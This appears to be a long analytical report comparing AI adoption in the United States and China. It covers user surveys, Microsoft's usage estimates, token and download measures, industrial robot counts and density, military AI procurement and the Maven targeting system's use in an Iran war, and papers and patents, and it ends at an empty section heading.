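The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that 50% of US adults used generative AI outside work in November 2025, up from 36% in August 2024. At that pace, the share would have been about 57% by June 2026.

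The Chinese percentage is not directly comparable with this. It counts 602 million users as 42.8% of about 1.4 billion people, which is China's whole population, including children and the elderly. China has roughly 980 million people aged 15 to 64. If four-fifths of the 700 million users were in that age group, 57% of the group would be users. Four-fifths is a guess, but any plausible figure would put the two countries' percentages close together, with more than twice as many users in China.

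The two countries may differ in how many people use AI for work. In CNNIC's survey, 32.5% of Chinese users, nearly 230 million people or about 23% of those aged 15 to 64, had AI write work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. The real gap is smaller than it looks, because the American rate of 41% is a share of people with jobs and some of the Chinese users who edited text or images were surely doing it for work.

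### Why Microsoft finds so few users in China

By Microsoft's measure, only 16.4% of people aged 15 to 64 in China used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, about half the American rate. That implies about 160 million Chinese users, less than a quarter of CNNIC's total for June. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft makes these estimates:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

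Suppose 30% of a country's Windows users use AI, 40% of its people have a computer, and the mobile factor is 1.5. Microsoft multiplies these figures to estimate that 18% of the country's people use AI, before a small correction for people who use both kinds of device. The mobile factor comes from ordinary web traffic, on the assumption that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their browsing. That assumption is weak in a country where many people use AI through a phone app and may never open a chatbot on a computer. Microsoft also looks only at people with at least 90 minutes of usage in a month.

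Misra and colleagues warn that the data for China are partly limited. When few users in a country share their data, Microsoft blends the local rate of AI use with the world average, so its estimate for that country partly reflects use elsewhere. Microsoft's figure for China rose by only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, while CNNIC's count grew by about 100 million in the first half of the year.

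Microsoft's figure for China in late 2025 is probably much too low. In the US, the American survey for the same period found 1.8 times Microsoft's rate, which seems reasonable because Microsoft doesn't count very light users. In China, CNNIC counted 3.8 times as many users as Microsoft's rate implies. CNNIC may well be generous about who counts as a user, but Doubao alone has 155 million weekly users, nearly as many as Microsoft estimates for all AI products in the country combined.

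| Source and date | Who it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, 2024 | Organisations with at least 500 staff | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, 2025, in CSIS | Apparently respondents' own regular use at work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Official business figures, 2025–26 | Larger manufacturers in China, firms of all sizes in the US | Over 30% | 17–20% |
| Microsoft, early 2026 | People aged 15 to 64 | 16.4% | 31.3% |
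| CNNIC, June 2026, and the American survey, November 2025 | Whole population in China, adults outside work in the US | Over 50% | 50% |

The figures vary so widely that almost any view can be supported by choosing one row. For individuals, I would put the most weight on the last row, because both of its figures come from efforts to describe the general public. For firms, nothing in the table is good enough to show which country is ahead.

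### Tokens, downloads and revenue

Usage records avoid some of these problems because they aren't affected by faulty memory or exaggeration. But each kind of record leaves out a large group of users.

Token totals measure how much text models process, which depends far more on the kind of work than on the number of people. If Claude Fable 5.2's entire bill in the Artificial Analysis tests was for output, the model produced about 660,000 tokens per task. About 450 such tasks use as many tokens as a million chatbot replies of 300 tokens each. A country with many programmers running agents could therefore process more tokens than one with far more users. Token totals are also higher when models use more words than they need.

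Download counts don't show how much an open-weight model is used, because one copy can serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. A company such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, may need to download a model only once, while an automated test might download the same files every night. Few of the best American models are open-weight, so a Chinese lead in downloads would show only that China's main models are downloaded more than America's secondary ones.

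Marketplaces such as OpenRouter, where developers can send requests to many companies' models from one account, include closed models as well as open ones. The top six models in OpenRouter's July 2026 ranking were all Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%*. They included models from Xiaomi, Tencent and Z.ai, and two versions of DeepSeek V4.

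This is good evidence that developers who shop around like Chinese models, but much weaker evidence about the market as a whole. The ranking omits customers such as a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft's cloud, as well as anyone using ChatGPT or Doubao. Ranking by tokens also favours cheap models. At list prices, $1,000 buys about 287 million output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 25 million from Fable 5.2, so the American model could process a tenth as many tokens and still bring in more money.

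Revenue shows that customers value a product enough to pay for it. Microsoft had sold more than 30 million paid seats for its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, by June 2026, and its Azure cloud business passed $100 billion in annual revenue, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pct* (2026). The Copilot figure is impressive for one product from one company, but employers can pay for seats that employees never use. Azure's revenue also includes storage, databases and many other services besides AI.

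Both Microsoft figures are worldwide. A Spanish insurer's Copilot seats add to American revenue, even though the insurer uses the AI in Spain. Revenue also excludes most of what Chinese developers give away. If a company runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own servers, then however useful the model is, its developer may earn nothing.

### Foreign use of Chinese models

I think foreign demand for Chinese models counts mostly towards innovation leadership, though Chinese commentators often treat it as proof of strength in applied AI. When Airbnb answers customers with Qwen, an American company is applying a model that a Chinese company supplied. CSIS points out that this demand may even raise American adoption, because some American firms are using AI more cheaply than they could with American models alone.

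The reasons for foreign use also vary. Microsoft found DeepSeek's strongest adoption in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. American companies sell few or no AI services in most of these places, so DeepSeek had little competition. In Africa, where it was also growing quickly, promotion and partnerships with firms such as Huawei helped. Adoption is better evidence of quality where users have alternatives, as when an American developer picks DeepSeek from a list that includes OpenAI's models.

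Foreign use of Chinese models is almost no guide to whether Chinese hospitals or factories use AI well. More than 90% of users in China prefer domestic models, according to China Daily (2025), so Chinese developers have a very large market even without foreign customers.

### Ding's argument about diffusion

Jeffrey Ding's doubts about China depend on a more general argument that invention matters less than a country's capacity to spread new technology. In 2021 he told Stanford HAI that research spending was only the first part of a pipeline. Because so much research was openly available, he thought people should also ask "who can adapt new advances across all the different potential applications".

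The argument relies on the fact that ideas spread more easily than the ability to use them. A textile company can download a strong model in an afternoon, but to benefit from it, the company also needs usable records, software that connects the model to its machines, and someone who can tell when the output is wrong. Ding thought talent was probably the biggest bottleneck to widespread adoption. He also wanted closer links between the organisations that do basic research, those that develop it further and those that sell applications. A country with a few brilliant laboratories and too few ordinary engineers would rank well for inventions but get much less economic benefit from those inventions.

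The user counts weigh against a simple version of Ding's argument that China has a diffusion deficit. China went from 249 million users to more than 700 million in 18 months. But using a chatbot takes only a phone and a few minutes, so it mostly avoids the bottlenecks Ding had in mind. His evidence about industrial software and smart sensors concerned businesses, and the newer business data fit his argument better. CSIS describes China's cloud adoption as relatively low, which makes it harder for firms to install and update AI systems. The official share of larger manufacturers using AI was just over 30% in December 2025 and "more than 30%" in June 2026, although such round numbers could hide several percentage points of growth.

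His argument is also a comparison, and the United States has not spread AI especially well. Misra and colleagues found that Americans used AI less than the country's income would predict. In late 2025 and early 2026, 18% of American firms used AI, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer business functions. According to CSIS, former NSCAI chair Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu now argue that American technology firms are distracted by artificial general intelligence while China concentrates on near-term uses.

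So Ding was probably right that China's research output is a poor guide to how widely its businesses use AI, but the data don't show that American businesses are far ahead. Surveys of software may also miss some of China's strongest uses of AI, such as in factory robots.

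## Counts of robots and driverless cars in service

Factory robots are easier to count than chatbot users because they are physical equipment, and counting them doesn't require estimating how often people use them. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association based in Frankfurt, publishes yearly figures by country, and most comparisons of Chinese and American robots rely on them.

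According to IFR's figures, China has far more robots than the United States but clearly fewer per worker. The comparison below covers only industrial robots, so it does not show which country leads in humanoid robots or driverless taxis.

### Nine to one in new robots

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total, up from 54%. American factories installed almost 38,500, a rise of 12%, and the United States passed Japan to become the second-largest market. China therefore installed about 9.2 robots for every one installed in the United States, up from 8.6 in 2024. The 2024 ratio is based on the 34,200 American installations in IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025).

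Almost all of the world's growth in robot installations in 2025 came from China. Worldwide installations rose by roughly 60,000, from 542,000 to just over 600,000, and China's rose by 59,000. Elsewhere, increases in countries such as the United States, India and Brazil roughly offset declines in countries such as Japan, Germany and Italy.

China had 2,027,000 industrial robots in service at the end of 2024, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025), and the United States had 393,700, a ratio of 5.1 to 1. China had 43.5% of the world's robots in service, a share that comes from IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), and bought 54% of those installed that year. Xinhua confused the stock of robots in service with annual purchases when it wrote that China's stock accounted for more than half of global demand.

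After the 2025 installations, China had at most about 2.4 million factory robots and the United States at most about 430,000. These are upper limits because they include any robots that factories retired. The world total was about 5 million, so China probably had a little under half.

China's lead in robots in service is smaller than its lead in purchases, partly because American factories buy many replacements. American factories installed 34,200 robots in 2024, but the number in service grew by only about 11,500, or 3%, so about two-thirds of the new robots replaced old ones. China installed 295,000 and its number in service grew by about 267,000, so only about a tenth of its new robots were replacements.

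### Fewer robots per worker

Robot density is the number of working industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. In 2025, the United States had a density of 323 and ranked eighth in the world, while China had 193 and ranked 19th, according to *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), a summary of International Federation of Robotics (IFR) data by the Swedish trade publication Evertiq. In 2024, the United States had 307 and China had 166, according to the IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*.

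The 2024 figures show how a country can have five times as many robots and still come out behind. Dividing the stock by the density gives the number of workers that IFR must have used:

- United States: 393,700 ÷ 307 × 10,000 = about 12.8 million workers
- China: 2,027,000 ÷ 166 × 10,000 = about 122 million workers

China had 5.1 times the robots but 9.5 times the workers, so its density was only 54% of the American figure.

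China bought about nine times as many new robots as the United States, but its manufacturing workforce is also much larger. If manufacturing employment in each country was about the same in 2025 as in the workforce numbers above, China installed 29 new robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers and the United States installed 30.

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 | 9.2 to 1 for China |
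| Working stock, end of 2024 | 2,027,000 | 393,700 | 5.1 to 1 for China |
| Robots per 10,000 workers, 2025 | 193 | 323 | 1.7 to 1 for the US |
| New robots per 10,000 workers, 2025 (calculated) | About 29 | About 30 | Roughly equal |

The totals are more useful for judging how much China's factories could produce in a war. The common judgement about applied AI is closer to a claim about how thoroughly each country uses a technology, so the rates are a better test of it. The United States still has more robots per factory worker than China. This density is also an imperfect guide, because it would rise if an American clothing company moved 5,000 sewing jobs abroad, even if no factory added robots.

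China's robot density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, or about 20% a year, and is catching up with that of the United States. If both countries kept growing at their 2025 percentage rates, China would draw level in about 2030 or 2031. If they instead kept adding the same number of robots per 10,000 workers as in 2025 (27 in China and 16 in the United States), China would draw level in about 2037. IFR expects Chinese installations to grow by 5% to 10% a year through 2029, which suggests a date between the two.

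### The mistake that put China ahead

Until April 2026, IFR's figures also showed China ahead of the United States in robot density. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world, behind South Korea and Singapore, with 470 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023, compared with 295 in the United States. Many reports on the technology race repeated the comparison.

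*China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a post by the blogger ameliakmichael, points out that a stock of 1.76 million robots and a density of 470 per 10,000 workers imply only about 37 million manufacturing workers. That is close to an official Chinese figure for "urban non-private units", a category left over from the command economy that excludes private companies. China's 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people. With 105 million workers, the density falls from 470 to 167.

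IFR then revised its figure to 166, using updated data from China's statistics bureau. ameliakmichael pointed out how similar this was to the 167, but the match is partly a coincidence, because the 167 was for 2023 and the 166 is for 2024, when China had about 15% more robots. IFR's new figure implies 122 million workers, very close to the census total with the self-employed included. IFR also reported that the density had grown by 17% in a year, which would put 2023 at about 142, close to the 143 found by dividing the 2023 stock by 123 million people.

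So IFR has probably gone from leaving out most of China's workers to counting nearly all of them. The American figure matches payroll statistics, which exclude the self-employed. Excluding the self-employed in China too would raise its 2025 density to roughly 224. The United States would still be ahead, but by 1.4 to 1 rather than 1.7 to 1.

The revision also makes old and new releases hard to combine. IFR gave a world average robot density of 162 for 2023 but now calls the 2025 average of 152 a record. South Korea's density fell from 1,220 in the 2024 figures to 1,066 in the 2025 figures, although its factories installed 30,000 robots in 2025. Another revision seems a more likely cause of the drop than Korean companies scrapping an eighth of their robots.

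None of this affects the robot counts, which ameliakmichael saw no reason to doubt. But analyses from 2024 or 2025 that put China ahead of the United States in robot density are unreliable on that point.

### Who buys the robots and who makes them

China's robots go mainly to a few industries. Electronics manufacturers installed 96,400 in 2025, carmakers 78,900, and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, according to China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026). Together they accounted for 72% of installations. Installations in food and beverages fell by 37%, after rising by 86% the year before. This is quite far from the even spread across the economy that the AI Plus initiative calls for, though some industries, such as electronics, have more use for robot arms than others, such as brewing.

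Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the new robots, or 55%, down from 57% in 2024, although China Daily presents the latest share as a stronger competitive position. Sales by Chinese suppliers rose by 15%, while sales by foreign ones rose by 27%, which the newspaper links to demand for high-end uses. The use of imported robots in Chinese factories is evidence that China applies the technology well, but not that it leads in developing it.

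IFR's president, Jane Heffner, attributes China's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. The timing fits, but other factors could also explain it. China's electric-car industry grew enormously over the same period, and IFR mentions an ageing population as a reason to automate. As an association of robot suppliers, IFR also has an interest in governments having such strategies.

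### How much of this is AI?

Many industrial robots use little or no AI. IFR (2026) follows the international standard, which defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". This definition does not require the robot to learn or perceive anything.

A typical welding robot follows a fixed program. A technician enters the positions for each weld, or guides the arm through them by hand, and the controller repeats the same path thousands of times. This works because the line delivers every car body to the same spot. If one arrives a few centimetres off, a robot without sensors will weld in the wrong place.

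AI becomes useful to robots when their surroundings vary. To pick parts out of a jumbled bin, a robot needs a camera and software that recognises each part and works out where to grip it. IFR expects advances in AI and machine vision to open up more uses of this kind, but it counts a robot with a learned vision system the same as one that follows a fixed path. If a company fits a vision system to an old arm, the count doesn't change. The count also excludes AI that runs without a robot, such as software that schedules production.

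The density rankings show that robot counts are a poor measure of AI. In 2024 Slovenia had 315 robots per 10,000 workers, slightly more than the United States, and South Korea had about four times the American figure. It would be strange to conclude that Slovenia was ahead of the United States in applied AI. Robots are better evidence that a country has factories with the engineers, maintenance staff and digital controls to use smarter machines, a capacity that AI may need later. Jeffrey Ding's argument about diffusion depends on that kind of capacity, which China is building on a very large scale.

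IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes China's current Five-Year Plan as shifting AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth. The plan began in 2026, so it can't have caused the record installations of 2025. Those installations mean that Chinese developers of robot software have the world's largest group of potential customers nearby.

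### Machines that depend on AI

Robots outside factories usually face less predictable surroundings. The IFR counts many of them separately as service robots, and worldwide shipments of professional service robots rose by 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000. Transport and logistics was the largest category, with 117,000. Even among these robots, a cart that follows a marked route through a warehouse needs much less AI than one that finds its own way through a hospital.

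A driverless taxi is a much clearer case of applied AI than a welding arm because it has to recognise and respond to unpredictable traffic. The main American service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its Chinese counterparts include Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. The number of rides with nobody at the wheel is a better measure of service than fleet size alone, because some cars may be idle or have a safety driver on board. Crash rates are informative only when compared with those of human drivers on similar roads, and a company that avoids motorways or bad weather will find it easier to achieve a good safety record.

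Humanoid robots are harder to judge from shipments, because one that a university buys for research, or that a local government buys for an exhibition hall, counts the same as one that moves boxes in a warehouse every day. A country could ship thousands without many of them doing commercial work.

Counts of industrial robots are therefore not enough to show whether the two countries are at parity in physical uses of AI or have specialised. China's strength in making and installing hardware should also help it with humanoids and driverless taxis, but a taxi company with fewer vehicles and better software could still run a better service.

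## Military purchases, exercises and combat use

Military AI is harder to count than factory robots, which an industry association can count because their owners have little reason to hide them. Armed forces hide much of what they own and tend to publicize the rest, so comparisons of military AI rely on purchase notices, parades, exercises and, for the United States, a recent war.

### What armed forces use AI for

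Most military AI sorts information. Satellites and drones collect far more imagery than analysts can look at, so a computer-vision model picks out the frames that seem to show a tank or a ship. Other software compares each sighting with radar or radio signals to estimate whether both come from the same object.

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: find the target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose a weapon and a time, strike, and assess the damage. A decision-support system can help with each step. It gathers sightings of targets on one screen and may propose what to strike first. An officer accepts or rejects the proposal.

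Planners use similar software to compare ways of carrying out an operation, and logistics staff use it to predict which engines will fail. Drones and other uncrewed vehicles need AI most when an enemy jams the radio link, because the operator can no longer steer them. A driverless taxi has to cope with confusing traffic, but nobody is normally trying to fool its sensors, as an enemy might with a military vehicle.

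The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), calls warfare built around AI "intelligentized" (智能化). Its doctrine describes three overlapping stages of modernization. Mechanization supplied ships, tanks and aircraft, informatization linked them through data networks, and intelligentization adds AI to analyse the data and speed up decisions. The PLA wants AI to help it find weak points in an enemy's network of sensors, communications and command posts, so that it can strike those points first.

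*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) found that the PLA had published no official guidance on how intelligentized warfare would work and had deliberately kept its definitions vague. As with the 70% target in AI Plus, outsiders can't say what would count as achieving intelligentized warfare.

### What Chinese units ask for

The best public evidence comes from notices in which PLA units invite companies to bid for work. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied these notices for several years. Its newest study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. The researchers translated them with a language model, then read a large subset themselves. They focused on intelligence, command and targeting, and left most drones and robots for later work.

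| Task | Examples of what PLA units requested |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | Software that predicts how political events will develop |
| Targeting | Detection of camouflaged people, damage assessment from drone images |
| Undersea detection | Recognition of submarines from sonar data |
| Command | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once, over more than 200 miles |
| Propaganda | A library of material for deepfakes, in at least ten languages |
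| Base security | One system with over 1,000 cameras and 250 drones |

Many of the requests were aimed at particular American strengths. For example, US submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones, and many requests were for ways to find things underwater. The PLA also doesn't fully trust the judgement of its own officers, which gives it a special reason to want decision-support systems.

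Some newer requests name particular models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes one from August 2025 for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents and analyse flight paths. Another was for DeepSeek-based software to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. Units may ask for DeepSeek by name for reasons other than performance, since the Jamestown Foundation describes a Chinese narrative in which DeepSeek's success is a political achievement in "algorithmic sovereignty".

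Chinese defence researchers don't always insist on using domestic AI. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that some have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train military AI systems. The PLA could therefore become good at applying AI while still depending partly on American inventions.

### Who wins the contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined suppliers, using 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 (72%) were companies that did not report any state ownership.

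Those companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. But their contracts were small. Among contracts with a published price, they received $100.8 million, about a quarter of the money that went to repeat winners, while state-owned firms received $242.9 million. The private share is an upper limit, because some companies that don't mention state ownership probably have ties to the state.

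Many private companies supply the PLA, but the old state-owned defence groups still get most of the money. The private companies make the PLA less dependent on a few slow suppliers than it used to be, though many procurement requests exclude companies less than three years old.

### Why a purchase notice doesn't prove a capability

A request shows that someone in the PLA wanted a product. Before the product can matter in a war, a company has to build it to the specification and make it work outside the laboratory. A PLA unit then has to connect it to sensors and weapons and train people to use it. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how well any of the systems performed or whether the PLA adopted them.

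Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give an accurate success rate, because the award data are missing a batch of contracts from early 2023 and the PLA may announce one purchase twice, first as an intention and later as a tender.

The prices suggest many of the purchases were trials. The 2,090 awards with a published price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, and many requests required results within three to six months. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Buying many small projects is a sensible way to learn what works, but many of them will fail.

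The PLA seems to be buying more AI. It published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%. The notices can make China look weaker than it is, because the PLA doesn't advertise its classified projects.

### What Chinese experts complain about

Bresnick read 130 articles on military AI published in Chinese journals between 2020 and 2022. Fifty-nine of them discussed obstacles to developing or using it. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of those 59, and defence-industry engineers and academics wrote most of the rest.

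Data was one of the main worries for Chinese authors writing about military AI. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and several authors doubted that exercises were intense enough to replace it. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because the enemy tries to deceive and nobody is sure what happened.

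The authors also thought testing was inadequate. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and China lacked agreed standards for how much testing was enough. Inadequate testing makes it harder to know when to trust a system. If officers can't tell why a system recommends something, they may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and some authors feared strikes on civilians or friendly troops, or an accidental war. Most of the authors Bresnick analysed believed the United States was ahead.

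There are reasons to discount these complaints somewhat. The authors may not have known about secret programmes, and engineers who want funding have a reason to describe a gap. Censorship, however, encourages understatement, because criticising the PLA can damage a career. The articles are also old by the standards of AI, and their doubts about whether it can handle abstract concepts now look mistaken. The PLA is still short of combat data, because better models don't give it experience of war.

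American forces have data problems too. In *Beyond Targeting* (2026), another CSET report, Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Emelia Probasco concluded that access to data was critical to getting the full benefit of decision-support systems. Unlike Chinese forces, American forces have combat data, even if they struggle to get it to the right people.

*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the PLA is ready for battle. The title is a term Chinese military writers use for the effects of long inexperience. The study draws on conversations with military personnel from countries including the United States, India and Japan who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land. Such encounters are useful evidence of how well crews handle their ships and aircraft, but much less so of how good their software is.

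### The Pentagon's view of China

In their latest annual report on China's military, released in December 2025, Pentagon officials wrote that Chinese language models narrowed the gap with American ones during 2024 (quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*, 2025). They also wrote that close links between civilian and military research give the PLA "an opportunity" to use private companies' breakthroughs, and they listed Chinese investments in uncrewed systems, intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. This fits the procurement notices well, but opportunities and investments are not evidence of working systems.

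According to the report, as quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), China "tested essential components" of its options for invading Taiwan during exercises in 2024, including strikes on targets at sea and on land and the blocking of ports. A navy can rehearse all of these operations with little or no AI.

At its September 2025 parade in Beijing, the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets, according to the technology site The Decoder. The parade is decent evidence that China has built these vehicles, but it doesn't show whether they can navigate when their signals are jammed.

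### American programmes and their cost

For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, most of it for uncrewed aircraft. In May 2025, the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract for the Maven Smart System, its best-known targeting software, to nearly $1.3 billion. That ceiling is more than twice the combined value of all the Chinese awards in CSET's data that list a price.

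The comparison is much less favourable to the United States than it looks, or at least much less certain. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and the $13.4 billion includes the aircraft as well as the software that flies them. The Chinese figure leaves out classified work and large weapons. In an earlier study of 343 Chinese contracts from 2020, CSET judged that the two militaries were spending roughly similar amounts on AI. More recently, a Washington consultancy estimated that China spends more than the United States on military equipment overall, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, but that estimate isn't specific to AI.

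The Pentagon also buys AI for ordinary office work. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chatbots to its workforce of millions, starting with Google's Gemini. Early user reviews were mixed.

Maven began in 2017 as a project to label objects in drone video. The present system, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets and assign weapons to them. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Probasco reported that about 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises could match a targeting cell of roughly 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than war, so the ratio probably overstates the software's benefit in combat, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would matter to a commander.

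### Maven in the war with Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds.

Seven teams working around the clock could check 1,000 targets in a day at ten minutes each, and a large headquarters has more staff than that. The pace therefore doesn't prove that nobody had time to check the targets. It also doesn't show how much time AI saved, since planners usually prepare many of their targets before a war starts.

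One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

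The deaths and Maven's large role in the campaign are not in serious doubt. It is still unclear whether the software proposed the school as a target, and whether officers would have caught the mistake if they had relied less on the software. Outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI could both be to blame. If a database wrongly lists a building as military, the software passes the error on, and officers may assume that someone has already checked the entry because it looks tidy on the screen.

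Militaries made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington blamed on faulty maps and databases. AI lets a headquarters process more targets in a day, so it can act on more old errors before anyone notices them. The human involvement that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on in November offers little protection if the person approving a target sees the same bad record.

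### Are the two militaries matched?

On the public evidence, the United States is clearly ahead of China in demonstrated military use of AI, because it has run a targeting system at great scale in a real war. Nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure whether the United States is also ahead in capability, or by how much, because the PLA may have good systems that it has never had occasion to use.

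Combat experience against Iran is also an imperfect guide to a war with China, which could do far more to jam communications and attack satellites. A system that works well with steady data links might do badly without them. The Iran record mainly shows that Maven was fast. Maven's accuracy is hard to judge without the Pentagon's findings on Minab and some idea of how many other strikes went wrong.

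The two countries seem to want similar things from AI, since the PLA's requests cover much the same tasks as American systems. Probasco and colleagues warned that America's lead in the best models doesn't mean its military will be better at putting AI to use. Andrew Lohn argued more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), also from CSET, that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit without a theory of how AI would lead to victory.

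Repeat orders would be some of the best evidence of Chinese progress. If one unit tries a decision-support system and the PLA then buys it for ten more units, the system probably works. But McFaul and colleagues point out that companies that do well on public contracts can move on to invitation-only ones, so later purchases of the most successful systems may not be public.

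## Papers, patents and borrowed ideas

Armed forces hide most of their AI work, but researchers usually publish theirs and companies usually patent it, so the public record of invention is much fuller. China leads on the simplest counts of papers and patents, while the United States leads on most measures of influence, though by less than it used to. The figures below are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

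| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of later citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

### Papers

Stanford HAI uses a program to pick out AI papers from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. It counts only papers in English, which leaves out some Chinese research. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each country.

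The biggest problem is that 39% of the 2024 papers have no known country. Among the rest, China's share is about 29% and the American share 12%. The missing labels also make it risky to compare years. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives China 23.2% of publications and 69.7% of patents, but these look like figures from the index's previous edition, because *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) had already cited the 69.7% for 2023. If so, China's share of all papers seems to have fallen by more than five points in a year, which probably reflects the missing labels more than any decline in Chinese research.

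The two countries' shares of papers and citations suggest that the average American paper is cited about one and a half times as often as the average Chinese one. The gap is narrowing among the most-cited papers. In 2021, the top 100 included 64 with American authors and 33 with Chinese authors. But citations are a rough guide to invention, because a survey of other people's work can be cited more often than a new method.

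Paper counts for narrow topics can swing sharply from year to year. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap* reports that Chinese papers on responsible AI at selected conferences rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while American ones fell from 788 to 394. The site interprets the jump as a structural shift in China's research focus. But it seems unlikely that American interest halved in a year, so a change in which papers were counted seems at least as likely an explanation.

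Paper counts also miss research that companies don't publish. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of the 100 most-cited of 2024, although they made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code. Paper counts probably make the United States look weaker than it is, since the leading American laboratories are among the most secretive.

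### Notable models

Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models by hand, choosing those that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. A small specialised model on the list counts as much as GPT-5. OpenAI made 19 of the 2025 models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, so a few companies' release habits strongly affect the national totals.

Epoch's updated data show that the United States and China both released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Li and Yin give the previous edition's figures for 2024, which were 40 American models and 15 Chinese ones. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the new totals of 50 and 30, because Epoch keeps adding older models to its list. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that both countries sped up and that China doubled its output. The United States leads on this measure, but it is unclear whether its lead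 is growing or shrinking.

### Patents and their citations

China's share of AI patents has grown from under 20% to nearly three-quarters, while the American share has fallen from a peak of 42.8% in 2015. Critics argue that subsidies and official targets have encouraged applicants to file patents of little value, so part of China's growth may have little to do with invention. The current Five-Year Plan still has a target for patents per 10,000 people, although it now specifies high-value ones.

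Later citations are meant to correct for this. If new patents keep citing an old one, it was probably useful. Stanford HAI found that just over half of these citations went to American patents, only 19% of which remained uncited, compared with 44% of Chinese patents.

This is decent evidence of American influence, but it has two weaknesses. First, the total covers patents granted since 2010, so it favours the country that patented more in the early years, because those patents have had longer to collect citations. Second, most citations are domestic, so an American patent cited by 20 other American patents may have had no influence abroad.

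### What Fang and colleagues found

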